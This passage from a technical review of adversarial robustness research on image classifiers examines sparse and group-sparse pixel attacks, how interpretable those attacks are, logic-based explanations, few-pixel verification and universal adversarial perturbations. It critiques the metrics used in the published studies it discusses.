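| Successes that still worked at a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
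| Successes that still worked at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

A pixel that is not on the image border has eight neighbours, so these rates mean that the same change would work at two or three of them on average. A different colour might work at others. The pixel that the search returned usually belongs to a small vulnerable patch, so it would be a mistake to attribute the misclassification to that pixel alone. Location still matters, because the change rarely worked at a random pixel.

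Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerable parts of an image are receptive fields, the patches that feed individual units in the network. A convolutional unit computes a weighted sum over its patch, so two adjacent pixels affect many of the same units. The similar neighbour rates in two very different networks fit this explanation. But Vargas and Su compared only immediate neighbours with random positions, so their results can't show how large the vulnerable patches are or whether their size matches that of the receptive fields.

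### Do changed pixels attract saliency?

Vargas and Su also suggested that adversarial perturbations work by disturbing the network's saliency map, much as a magician misdirects an audience. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2021) examined this idea by comparing a ResNet's saliency maps for CIFAR-10 images before and after one-pixel and PGD attacks. The maps came from guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation produces a gradient map by passing only positive signals back through active units. Grad-CAM produces a coarser map by weighting the outputs of a late convolutional layer by their gradients for a class.

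After one-pixel attacks, the guided backpropagation map for the predicted class shifted towards the changed pixels, while the map for the true class hardly changed. The bright area in the Grad-CAM map sometimes moved towards the changed pixels and sometimes away from them. PGD attacks blurred the guided backpropagation map around the object. They left the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class in roughly the same place but strongly distorted the one for the true class.

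Kotyan and Vargas take these results as support for the idea that perturbations divert the network. However, they count movement in either direction as support, so it is hard to see what movement would count against the idea. They also rely on a handful of example images and do not measure how often each pattern occurs. Finally, saliency maps can change greatly when the prediction does not, so a change in the map may not have caused the error.

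### Attacks that change whole regions

If the vulnerable units are patches, attacks that change patches might be easier to interpret than attacks on scattered pixels. Xu and colleagues designed StrAttack for this purpose. It divides the image into blocks (13 by 13 pixels on ImageNet) and computes the ℓ2 norm of the change in each block. The attack minimises the sum of these norms along with the usual attack loss and the overall size of the perturbation. Penalising the sum pushes the change in many blocks to exactly zero.

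On CIFAR-10, with random target labels, StrAttack changed an average of 487 of the 3,072 colour values, while Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack changed 2,956. On ImageNet, StrAttack changed about 52,000 values, or roughly a fifth of the image, which is sparse only compared with dense attacks.

Xu and colleagues measure a perturbation's interpretability by how much of it falls on entries whose saliency exceeds a threshold. Their score is the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation on those entries divided by its total ℓ2 norm, so it is 1 if all the change falls there and 0 if none does. The square of the score is the share of the squared change on those entries.

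Xu and colleagues' main result uses class activation maps, which combine the outputs of the last convolutional layer using the weights for a class. Over 500 ImageNet examples, the average score was 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. StrAttack's advantage depends on the choice of saliency map. It was much less clear with a version of the JSMA map, and they concede that it does not look significant there.

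*GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, ICLR 2025) presents a sparser group attack. It first chooses which pixels to change, lowering the penalty for changing pixels near those it has already altered, and then minimises the size of the changes. In attacks on a ResNet-50 on ImageNet where any wrong label counted as success, GSE and StrAttack both always succeeded, but GSE changed an average of 1,629 pixels and StrAttack changed 7,265.

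Sadiku and colleagues used the JSMA-based interpretability score to compare GSE with five other attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset, with nine or ten target labels per image. They set the saliency threshold at percentiles from the 50th to the 90th. GSE scored higher than the other group attacks, especially at the higher thresholds. Two attacks on scattered pixels scored below all the group attacks. One of these was Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, but the other was a gradient attack, so the use of gradients can't fully explain the ranking. Attacks on scattered pixels may also score lower because they make larger changes, whose effects the gradient at the original image predicts less accurately.

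Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) present ATOS in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*. ATOS uses overlapping windows instead of fixed blocks, and the version they scored for interpretability also limits the largest change to any entry. In their plots for the hardest target labels, ATOS scored higher than StrAttack on every network they tested. It scored about the same as Homotopy, an older group attack that they ran only on CIFAR-10 because it was so slow.

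### The score that chance would give

An attack can rank above the others in these comparisons even if its overlap with the map is no greater than chance. A perturbation spread evenly over the image would score the square root of the share of entries marked, which is 0.71 if the map marks half the entries, 0.50 if it marks a quarter and 0.32 if it marks a tenth. StrAttack's average of 0.77 is therefore better than an even spread only if the class activation maps marked less than about 59% of the image, and Carlini and Wagner's 0.65 only if they marked less than about 42%.

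An even spread is also too weak a baseline for photographs with a central object. Their class activation maps will tend to be bright in the middle, so a square of random noise at the centre could score well even though it was made without using the network. A fairer test would use noise with the same area and size as the attack's perturbation, placed both at random and at the centre. The result would be more informative if the attack still scored higher than the central noise, particularly on photographs with the object near an edge.

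Another problem with the JSMA-based score is that the map and the attack use the same gradients. Xu and colleagues simplify the map to two classes. If raising an entry increases the target's score at rate a and reduces the true class's score at rate c, the entry's saliency is a × c when both rates are positive. StrAttack is designed to reduce the true class's lead over the target, which shrinks at rate a + c as the entry rises. Since a + c is at least 2√(ac), raising an entry with a saliency of 9 shrinks the lead at a rate of at least 6. The attack's first step therefore pushes hard on every entry with high saliency.

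The map also misses half of the useful directions. If darkening an entry would raise the target's score and lower the true class's, then a and c are both negative and the entry's saliency is zero. The attack can still darken that entry, but doing so lowers its interpretability score. If half of an attack's squared change consisted of such darkening, it could score at most 0.71, so a low score is as hard to interpret as a high one.

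### Grouping produces compact regions

Group attacks often change a few connected areas, which look more like parts of an object than scattered dots do, but the attacks are designed to produce such areas. Sadiku and colleagues varied the number of steps during which GSE favoured pixels near those it had already changed. Increasing this number from 10 to 100 reduced the average number of separate clusters on ImageNet from 16.3 to 4.4. The attack succeeded on every image at every setting, and the average number of changed pixels stayed between 1,260 and 1,558. The same network was thus vulnerable to both scattered and compact changes, and the attack's settings determined which appeared.

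ATOS favours compact regions because it penalises each window that contains a change. Once the penalty is sharp, it is about 1 for a window if anything inside it changes and 0 otherwise. On CIFAR-10 the windows are 4 by 4 pixels and move one pixel at a time, so a pixel away from the border lies in 16 of them, and changing it adds about 16 to the total penalty. Changing the pixel beside it adds only about 4 more, because the two pixels share 12 windows, while changing a distant pixel adds another 16. A compact patch therefore has a much smaller penalty than the same number of scattered pixels, whether or not it lies on an object.

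Heshmati and colleagues ran ATOS with and without grouping. On a ResNet-152, the attack needed an average of 98 pixels without grouping and 666 with it. On a vision transformer, the figures were 211 and 860. Most of the pixels in a grouped region seem to be there because the penalty favours neighbouring pixels. This makes it doubtful that group attacks in general change only the minimum needed to succeed, which is how Xu and colleagues describe StrAttack's regions.

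The network's design can also affect which regions change. Heshmati and colleagues observed that even their ungrouped changes, when made to fool a vision transformer, followed the square patches that the network divides its input into. Changes made to fool ordinary networks lay only partly on the object. For two adversarially trained networks, the grouped changes looked more like meaningful features of the new class. They illustrate this with only two photographs, but it suggests that how recognisable a perturbation looks depends on the network's training as well as on the attack.

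Examples of recognisable changes also leave a lot of room for interpretation. In one of Xu and colleagues' images, the changes that switch the label from "ostrich" to "unicycle" match the shape of a unicycle's frame. In another, the changes that switch the label from "goose" to "sorrel" (a horse) fall on the goose's head. Xu and colleagues treat both as meaningful, although the first set resembles the target and the second covers part of the original object. If a match with either object counts, an apparent match is more likely to arise by chance.

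### Overlap with the object's bounding box

*SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) compares the changed pixels with a human-drawn box around the object rather than with a saliency map. Its attack, also called SAIF, limits both the number of changed colour values and the size of each change. With 600 changed values and no effective limit on size, the attack made two ImageNet networks give the chosen wrong label on every test image.

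Their localisation score divides the number of changed values inside the box by the number of values in the box, the perturbation or both. This works for comparing two boxes of similar size, but not for comparing a box with a sparse perturbation. A 299 by 299 colour image has about 268,000 values. If the box covers half of them, 600 changes inside it score only about 0.004, while a perturbation that changes every value scores 0.5. A sparse attack can therefore score far below a dense one even when all its changes are inside the box.

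A simpler measure would be the share of changed values that fall inside the box. A box that covers half the image will contain about half of all randomly placed changes. Imtiaz and colleagues observe in their examples that SAIF mostly changes pixels inside the box, but how much this means depends on how large the boxes are.

### Hiding one class and promoting another

The location of a change does not show how it affects the classifier. In *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of perturbation by their effect. "Obscuring noise" makes it harder for the network to identify the true class, while "leading noise" pushes it towards the wrong one. Xu and colleagues describe the same two effects in pictures that contain both the original and the target object. In their examples, the attack suppresses the region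 that the class activation map links to the true label and strengthens the region linked to the target.

Another weakness of the JSMA map is that it multiplies the two effects, so a pixel that only hides the true class or only promotes the target scores zero. An attack that used separate pixels for the two tasks would look uninterpretable on this map, although its changes would be easy to explain. To test directly which effect each group of changed pixels has, one could apply each group alone and record which class scores change.

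A perturbation's effect on other networks is better evidence of a shared pattern than its overlap with a saliency map. Xu and colleagues made targeted perturbations for one ImageNet network and tested them on six others. The target class was among the other network's five highest-scoring classes for 25% to 28% of StrAttack's perturbations and 15% to 25% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack. A class picked at random from 1,000 would be there 0.5% of the time. The perturbations therefore seem to contain something that several networks associate with the target class. But Carlini and Wagner's dense attack came within three percentage points of StrAttack on four of the six networks, so this shared signal does not depend on compact regions.

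Lin and colleagues give a more extreme example. They used one network, VGG-16, to choose changes to only four of the roughly 150,000 colour values in a picture of a panda. Another network, VGG-19, then labelled the changed picture "mink" with 97.9% confidence. However, this is a single example, and the two networks are very similar.

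## Proofs: what a few-pixel change implies about boundaries and explanations

A saliency map only estimates which pixels matter, while a logic-based explanation is stricter. A set of pixels is sufficient if keeping their values fixed guarantees the same label, whatever values the other pixels take. A set is class-changing if giving its pixels new values can change the label while all the other pixels stay the same. Every successful few-pixel attack finds a class-changing set.

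Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove that an image's sufficient sets determine its class-changing sets, and vice versa. They call a minimal sufficient set, one that stops being sufficient if any pixel is removed, an abductive explanation, because it answers "Why this label?". A minimal class-changing set is a contrastive explanation, which answers "Why not another label?".

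### Why the sets must overlap

Every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every class-changing set. Suppose a sufficient set S and a class-changing set C had no pixel in common. Some change to the pixels in C alters the label. But this change leaves every pixel in S at its original value, so the label must also stay the same, which is a contradiction.

Conversely, a set S that overlaps with every class-changing set must be sufficient. If it were not, some new values for the pixels outside S would change the label, and those pixels would form a class-changing set that does not overlap with S. The minimal sufficient sets are the "minimal hitting sets" of the minimal class-changing sets, meaning that each one overlaps with all of them but would miss at least one if it lost any pixel. By the same argument, the minimal class-changing sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient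 sets.

Suppose a classifier of four-pixel images returns class A exactly when pixel 1 is white and at least one of pixels 2 and 3 is white. If all four pixels are white, blackening pixel 1 changes the label, and so does blackening pixels 2 and 3 together. The minimal class-changing sets are therefore {1} and {2,3}. A sufficient set must contain pixel 1 and at least one of pixels 2 and 3, so the minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {1,3}. Pixel 4 is in none of these sets because the classifier ignores it.

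Pixel 1 is in every sufficient set because changing it alone can change the label. In general, a pixel is in every sufficient set exactly when it can change the label on its own. A single successful attack on a real network shows that every sufficient set for that image includes at least one of the changed pixels.

The theorem builds on 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, had already proved a version that does not depend on a particular image. It compares sets of pixel values that guarantee a label in every image containing them with sets that always rule that label out. A set that guarantees the label and a set that rules it out must disagree about at least one pixel, since otherwise an image could contain both. In the four-pixel example, "1 and 2 white" guarantees class A, "2 and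 3 black" rules it out, and they disagree about pixel 2.

One experiment used neural networks trained to distinguish 5s from 6s, with every pixel either black or white. In an image of a 5, only a patch of 20 pixels could vary. Any one black pixel in the patch guaranteed the label "5", and the label changed to "6" only when all 20 were white. The guarantee also depends on the pixels outside the patch, which stayed fixed, so one black pixel doesn't explain the prediction by itself.

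### The 47 pixels in an image of a 7

Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, checked every pixel of ten MNIST digits for single-pixel attacks. Their network had three hidden layers of ten units each and an accuracy of 92%. The units were ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and otherwise output zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is a linear function of the pixels. They treated one pixel at a time as an unknown and used a constraint solver to look for a valid value that would change the label without switching any unit.

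In an image of a 7, 47 of the 784 pixels each had a value that changed the label, always to 9. The image of a 5 had 36 such pixels, the image of a 0 had 25, and the images of the other seven digits had between one and six each.

Every sufficient set for this 7 must therefore contain all 47 pixels, if the guarantee covers the same range of pixel values as the attack. A set guaranteed only against smaller changes could omit some of them. More than 47 pixels may be necessary, because the solver ignored changes that switch a unit on or off. Gopinath and colleagues also found 75 two-pixel attacks on the 7 that used none of the 47 pixels. A sufficient set must include at least one pixel from each of these pairs, so even the smallest has more than 47 pixels.

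These results can test saliency maps without relying on where the object is. Gopinath and colleagues ranked the pixels by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's score, much as a basic saliency map does. The top 39 pixels included only 9 of the 47 that every sufficient set must contain. The top 235 included 23, which is more than the 14 or so expected by chance but still only about half. One likely reason is that the gradient only measures how a tiny change affects the score for "7", while an attack's success also depends on the score for "9" and on how far the pixel can move. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value raised the number in the top 39 from 9 to 19.

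### Necessary for a guarantee, but not for accuracy

A pixel can be in every sufficient set without contributing to the network's accuracy. The linear classifier with one heavily weighted margin pixel does not rely on that pixel, but every sufficient set must contain it because darkening it changes the label. The guarantee has to hold for every combination of the other pixels' values, and most of these combinations look nothing like ordinary images. The 47 pixels in the 7 are needed to rule out every change of label, but the network might classify ordinary 7s just as well without them.

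Conversely, a pixel can contribute to accuracy without being necessary. In the linear classifier with 10,000 equal weights, changing the label requires darkening just over 100 pixels, so no single pixel is in every sufficient set. But a sufficient set can leave out only about 100 pixels, and the remaining 9,900 are too many to be a useful explanation, even though the classifier is very simple.

Single-pixel changes can still help uncover a cue in the data. Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) trained a set of decision trees to distinguish real MNIST digits from computer-generated ones, with 80% accuracy on test images. In a real 6, many of the pixels that could each change the predicted label on their own were at the edge of the image. Generated digits sometimes had grey pixels there, while real digits rarely did, so an edge pixel was informative about the correct label. Establishing this required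 inspecting the training images, because the theorem only concerns the classifier. A direct test of whether the classifier relies on the edge pixels would also compare its accuracy with and without them.

They also compared small class-changing sets with SHAP, a method that scores pixels by fitting a simple model to the classifier near one image. Over 100 images, the class-changing sets averaged 60 pixels. About 40% of these pixels were also among the top-scoring SHAP pixels when the same number were selected, compared with about 8% for pixels chosen at random.

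### How far exact computation scales

A simple way to find a minimal sufficient set starts with every pixel fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, a verifier tries to prove that no allowed change to the released pixels can alter the label. If the proof fails, the pixel is fixed again. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) notes that VeriX, a leading method of this kind, needs one query per input feature. Each exact query is generally NP-hard, and *FAME* (2026) concludes that exact verification does not scale to large networks. Decision trees are far easier, since *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a polynomial-time method for listing all minimal sets of features that can change the class.

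De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, computed sufficient sets for convolutional networks with up to about 230,000 ReLUs. Their guarantees hold only when the free pixels change by a limited amount, such as a quarter of the full range on MNIST. On the largest network, the standard procedure took about four hours per digit and returned an average of 452 of the 784 pixels. For CIFAR-10 images it took about seven hours.

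These sets may be far from minimal. The verifier had 60 seconds per query, and a pixel stayed in the set whenever time ran out. On the largest network, the standard procedure found no label change for any of the 452 pixels. De Palma and colleagues therefore propose recording unresolved pixels separately and letting them vary in later queries, which makes label changes easier to find. This took 74 minutes per digit and returned 207 pixels with a confirmed label change and 249 unresolved ones. These figures are averages over only three images. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), which presents another method for provable explanations, also acknowledges that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models.

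Other verifiers try to prove that changing a few pixels to any valid values cannot alter the label. An MNIST digit has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels, so checking each set separately is impractical. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) presents CoVerD, which checks larger overlapping blocks of pixels. If no change to a block can alter the label, every five-pixel set inside it is safe.

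Robustness to few-pixel changes is harder to verify because the set of allowed images is not convex, and fast verifiers usually work with convex regions. If only one pixel may change, the midpoint between two images that change different pixels lies outside the set, because it changes both pixels at half strength. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) worked out the smallest convex region that contains all the allowed images and showed how to compute exact linear bounds over it. This made the leading verifier about three times as fast on its hardest benchmarks.

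*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results so far. Its verifier approximates the network by linear bounds and adds up the largest effects that the permitted number of pixels could have. If this does not prove the label safe, the verifier divides the problem into cases according to where some of the changed pixels lie, and sends the most difficult cases to an exact solver. The researchers tested 13 small networks and left out images with a known attack within the pixel limit. The verifier proved 99.8% of the rest safe against changes to three pixels and 86.6% against changes to five. With six pixels, the rate ranged from 8.5% to 88.7% depending on the network. On CIFAR-10, the researchers tested only three-pixel changes on one network, and the verifier succeeded on four of five images.

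If no five-pixel change can alter a digit's label, every class-changing set has at least six pixels. No single pixel is then necessary, and any 779 of the 784 pixels form a sufficient set, so the proof gives no reason to single out any pixel as important.

### The Hamming-distance argument

A verifier can prove that an attack needs more than a certain number of pixels. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance*, argue for an approximate upper bound. In a ReLU network with m classes, they argue, an attacker should be able to reach any chosen class by changing about m entries of the input. The number of changed entries is the Hamming distance between the original and altered inputs, or the ℓ0 count of the perturbation.

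The argument begins with a space divided into cells by m flat boundaries. Each boundary has a linear score whose sign shows which side a point is on, so each cell corresponds to a pattern of m signs. Changing one input raises or lowers each score at a fixed rate. If the signs of these rates match the target cell's pattern, a large enough change reaches that cell. With 20 boundaries there are about a million sign patterns, so we would need about a million inputs to expect one match. But changing two inputs together in different proportions can produce 40 patterns. With 250 inputs there are 31,125 pairs, which give about 1.2 million chances to match. In a random test with 250 inputs, the pairs covered only about 35% of all patterns because many pairs produced the same patterns. Coverage rose quickly towards 100% with more inputs.

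The construction for a deep network follows a path through the class scores:

1. Take the original image and any image of the target class. Move along the straight line between them and record the m class scores on the way.
2. Return to the original image, choose any m inputs and freeze all the others.
3. Near the current image the network is linear, so the effect of the m inputs on the m scores gives m equations in m unknowns. Solve them to find the changes that move the scores along the recorded path.
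4. Continue until a ReLU switches on or off, then solve the new equations. Stop when the scores equal those of the target image.

The final image has the same scores as the target image and therefore the same label. It differs from the original in at most m inputs, because every step changes the same ones.

Suppose there are two classes and the attacker can change two inputs. Raising the first input by 1 raises the first score by 2 and the second score by 1. Raising the second input by 1 raises the first score by 1 and lowers the second score by 1. To lower the first score by 1 and raise the second by 4, the attacker must raise the first input by 1 and lower the second by 3.

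This procedure can fail if the inputs do not affect the scores independently, because the equations may then have no solution. Shamir and colleagues argue that this has probability zero for a random matrix, but trained networks are not random. For example, each hidden layer in Gopinath and colleagues' network has only ten units. If one of them is off, small changes to the pixels can move the ten scores in at most nine independent directions, so the procedure may be unable to follow the path.

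The procedure can also get stuck at a point where a ReLU switches, if the new equations lead back across the switch. Allowing one more input to change gives it a choice of directions and so a way out, which is why Shamir and colleagues predict a distance of m + 1. But the steps might also keep shrinking and never reach the target. Shamir and colleagues have not ruled this out, so their prediction for deep networks is plausible but unproven.

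Shamir and colleagues tested the predicted distance on MNIST, which has ten classes (m = 10), using a network with one hidden layer of 256 units and an accuracy of 95.72%. They made the network classify an image of a 7 as each of the other nine digits by changing the same 11 pixels by different amounts. Many runs failed to reach the target, but the successful ones closely matched all ten target scores. They found no solution with ten pixels. The experiment supports the predicted distance, but only for one small network.

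### Limits on pixel values

The argument assumes that every input can take any real value. Shamir and colleagues say it therefore doesn't apply directly to images, and leave the case of limited values as an open problem. Even the two-input example above fails if both inputs are pixels with values between 0 and 1, since neither can fall by 3.

The linear classifier with 10,000 equal weights shows how much limits on pixel values matter. With unlimited values, lowering one pixel by just over 100 changes the label, but with values between 0 and 1, an attack must change just over 100 pixels. Both cases have two classes, so the number of classes can't determine how many pixels an attack needs once values are limited. The pixel count depends on the margin and how much each pixel can reduce it.

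The number of classes can also be far too high an estimate of how many values an attack must change. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but σ-zero changed a standard network's label by altering a median of five colour values. Shamir and colleagues' construction reproduces every score of a target image, while an ordinary attack only has to raise one wrong class's score above the right one's.

Shamir and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training should not affect whether adversarial examples exist within this distance, because it changes neither the number of classes nor the network's piecewise linearity. This may be true when pixel values are unlimited, but Zhong and Liu's results on CIFAR-10 suggest that, for real images, training against sparse attacks can remove at least some few-pixel vulnerabilities.

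### Any pixels will do

The construction is supposed to work with any choice of m + 1 inputs, so it does not identify which pixels matter to the network. Shamir and colleagues chose the 11 pixels that varied most across the training images, a criterion that does not depend on the network.

If every set of 11 pixels in an MNIST digit could change the label, a sufficient set could leave out at most ten of the 784 pixels, so it would have to include even background pixels that are black in nearly every digit. The construction would then explain why few-pixel attacks exist without showing that the network uses the changed pixels to recognise digits.

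All images that differ from the original only in the same 11 pixels form an 11-dimensional slice of the input space. If the argument is right, decision boundaries divide this slice into regions that cover all ten classes when pixel values are unlimited. Some of these regions may lie well outside the range of valid images.

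## Geometric measurements: perturbation directions shared by many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that pushes most images across a decision boundary. This would be hard if the boundaries near different images faced unrelated directions, so the existence of such perturbations suggests that a network is sensitive to some of the same directions in many images. Researchers have since measured how concentrated these directions are and how the boundary curves along them.

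### Building a universal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, build the pattern from a sample of images, using DeepFool to find the shortest route to a boundary:

1. Start with an empty pattern.
2. Add the current pattern to the next image. If the label changes, move on to another image.
3. If it does not, run DeepFool on the altered image to find the smallest extra change that would work, and add that change to the pattern.
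4. If the pattern is now too large, shrink it. Under an ℓ∞ limit this means clipping each entry, and under an ℓ2 limit it means scaling the whole pattern down.
5. Go through the images repeatedly until the pattern fools the desired share of them.

The patterns were made from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class. Each pattern was limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale or an ℓ2 norm of 2000, each about 4% of a typical image's norm. The table shows fooling rates on 50,000 other images. The last column gives the range for patterns made for the other five networks.

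| Network | Own pattern, ℓ2 size 2000 | Own pattern, ℓ∞ size 10 | Other networks' patterns, ℓ∞ size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 46.2–74.0% |
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 43.8–71.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–63.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 47.7–56.5% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 39.2–73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 39.8–73.1% |

The ℓ∞ patterns worked almost as well on new images as on the ones used to build them, with a gap of at most two percentage points. Even a pattern built from 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

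These patterns transferred between networks much better than SparseFool's perturbations did. The lowest transfer rate was 39.2%, while a random vector of ℓ2 size 2000 fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of images. The comparison is not exact, because the transferred patterns can be almost twice as long as that vector. Different networks evidently share some of their vulnerable directions.

The new labels were concentrated on a few classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from class A to class B whenever GoogLeNet labelled most of the altered images of class A as B. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster pointed to the same "dominant" label, although the algorithm did not target any particular label. The researchers hypothesise that dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space. But the clusters would also appear if the pattern contained something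 that the network associates with those labels.

A network has many universal perturbations. Running the algorithm on GoogLeNet five times, with the images in a different order each time, produced five patterns that looked alike but were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of at most 0.1 between any two. This diversity makes them hard to remove by retraining. The researchers trained VGG-F for five more passes through the data, adding one of ten universal perturbations to about half of the images. A newly computed pattern still fooled the retrained network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before. Further rounds of retraining did not lower this rate.

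### Comparing the boundary normals

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise would need an ℓ2 norm of about 20,000 to change the label of most ImageNet photographs. That is roughly √d times the norm of the shortest adversarial perturbation, where d is the number of input dimensions. Since d is about 150,000, the nearest boundary is only about 50 away. If the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, the best universal perturbation would be about as long as the random noise, but the one the researchers found was a tenth as long.

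One test for shared boundary orientations computes the shortest adversarial perturbation for each of many images and scales it to length 1, which gives the unit normal to the decision boundary near that image. It then stacks the normals as the columns of a matrix and computes the matrix's singular values.

Each singular value belongs to a direction in the image space, and its square is the sum of the squared components of all the normals along that direction. The first direction captures as much of the normals' total squared length as any single direction can. Each later direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining squared length as possible.

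Suppose two normals, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), have a total squared length of 2. The direction midway between them captures 1.8 of this, and the perpendicular direction captures the remaining 0.2. If the normals were perpendicular, each value would be 1. If they were parallel or opposite, the values would be 2 and 0, and the matrix would have rank 1, with only one non-zero singular value.

A two-class linear classifier always gives rank 1. Its boundary is a single plane, so the shortest path to it from any image runs along the weight vector, forwards for one class and backwards for the other. Adding the same vector to every image can therefore fool the classifier on only one class, because it moves images of the other class further from the boundary. With more classes, each normal is the difference between two classes' weight vectors, so the normals of a 1,000-class linear classifier span at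 most 999 dimensions, however many pixels the images have.

The singular values fell quickly for CaffeNet but slowly for a matrix of random unit vectors, so the normals near different images share a relatively small set of directions. To test whether these directions matter for new images, the researchers drew a random vector with ℓ2 norm 2000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors.

| Perturbation of ℓ2 size 2000 | Fooling rate on CaffeNet |
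|---|---|
| Random vector from the whole image space | 10% |
| Random vector from the top 100 directions | about 38% |
| Optimised universal perturbation | 85% |

The restriction helps because it gives random vectors a larger component along the boundary normals. If a normal lies entirely in the span of the 100 directions, a random vector of length 2000 from that span typically has a component of 2000/√100 = 200 along the normal, well over the 50 or so needed to reach the boundary. A random vector of the same length from the whole space typically has a component of only about 5.

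But a random component points away from the boundary half the time. If each image had a single flat boundary nearby, random vectors from the 100 directions could change at most half of the labels on average. This may account for some of the gap between 38% and 85%. The optimised perturbation also has an advantage because the algorithm chose its direction to fool as many images as possible.

### Curved boundaries

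In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues asked whether flat boundaries with correlated normals can explain such short perturbations. They measure length in units of an image's distance to the nearest boundary, which they assume is the same for all images. They prove that if the boundaries are flat and their normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace, there is a vector of length √(em)/δ (e ≈ 2.72) such that either adding or subtracting it changes the label of all but a fraction δ of the images.

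With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.2, this length is about 260. The universal perturbation for CaffeNet was only about 40 long in these units (2000 divided by 50). The researchers note that the normals of deep networks typically span more dimensions than there are classes, so the flat model guarantees only rather long perturbations. Shorter ones may still exist, but the model leaves much of the vulnerability unexplained.

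Their alternative relies on curvature. Suppose an image is 1 unit from a flat boundary. A step parallel to the boundary never reaches it. Now suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 5 that encloses the image, with its centre 4 units away. The nearest point on the boundary is still 1 unit from the image, but a sideways step of 3 units in either direction also reaches the boundary, because 3² + 4² = 5². A boundary that wraps around the image in this way is positively curved.

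If the decision boundaries near most images are positively curved along the same directions, a step along those directions can cross them even if their normals point in different directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that when the boundaries share this curvature along most directions in an m-dimensional subspace, a vector of length about 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ changes the classifier's label for most images. The constant κ measures the curvature, so stronger curvature allows a shorter perturbation. With κ = 0.01 and m = 100, the length is about 20. The proof implies that random vectors from the subspace should often change labels too, so the explanation is easy to test.

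The test used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The researchers computed the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives describing curvature, at boundary points near 100 training images. They averaged these matrices, kept the directions with the largest average curvature and drew random vectors from their span. These vectors were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most images, yet they fooled it on nearly 85% of new images. The 2016 algorithm achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the leading directions of the boundary normals did worse.

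Curvature therefore predicted universal perturbations better than the normals did in this network. For CaffeNet on ImageNet, the researchers plotted cross-sections of the boundary instead of repeating the full test. The boundary was strongly curved in the direction of the universal perturbation but nearly flat in random directions, even though the algorithm that computed the perturbation was not designed to find curvature. SparseFool's assumption of local flatness can thus be a good approximation in most directions but fail in the few that matter most for universal perturbations.

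LeNet and Network in Network, both trained on CIFAR-10, also had overlapping sets of curved directions. The researchers suggest that this overlap is why universal perturbations transfer. They did not establish why training produces these directions, so the overlap could reflect patterns in the data or similarities in how convolutional networks process any image.

### Perturbing a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, made universal perturbations by trying to disturb one hidden layer as much as possible, rather than by looking for a decision boundary. They expected the disturbance to spread and change the label.

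The Jacobian of a layer is a matrix that gives the rate at which each of the layer's outputs changes with each input value. Multiplying it by a small perturbation gives the approximate change in those outputs. The attack looks for the perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit that maximises the total size of this change over a batch of images. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the batch's stacked Jacobians.

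For one layer of VGG-19 and 64 images, the stacked matrix would take about 30 terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets avoid storing it by using the power method, which needs only products of the matrix with a vector. They start with a pattern, compute its effect on the layer, and trace that effect back to the input to see which changes would strengthen it. They keep only the sign of each entry in the result, as in FGSM, and use those signs as the next pattern. They repeat this until the pattern settles.

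The best patterns computed from 64 images, with an ℓ∞ size of 10, fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet50 on 44%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reached about 78% on the two VGG networks, but they used 10,000 images. In a direct comparison, Khrulkov and Oseledets ran the older algorithm with 128 images and obtained only about 20%.

The perturbations again transferred well. The pattern made for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, more than either network's own pattern. Layers near the input generally gave the best results. Some patterns resembled published pictures of what activates GoogLeNet's edge detectors. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that networks of many designs learn to detect edges, and that edge-like noise disrupts this step in all of them.

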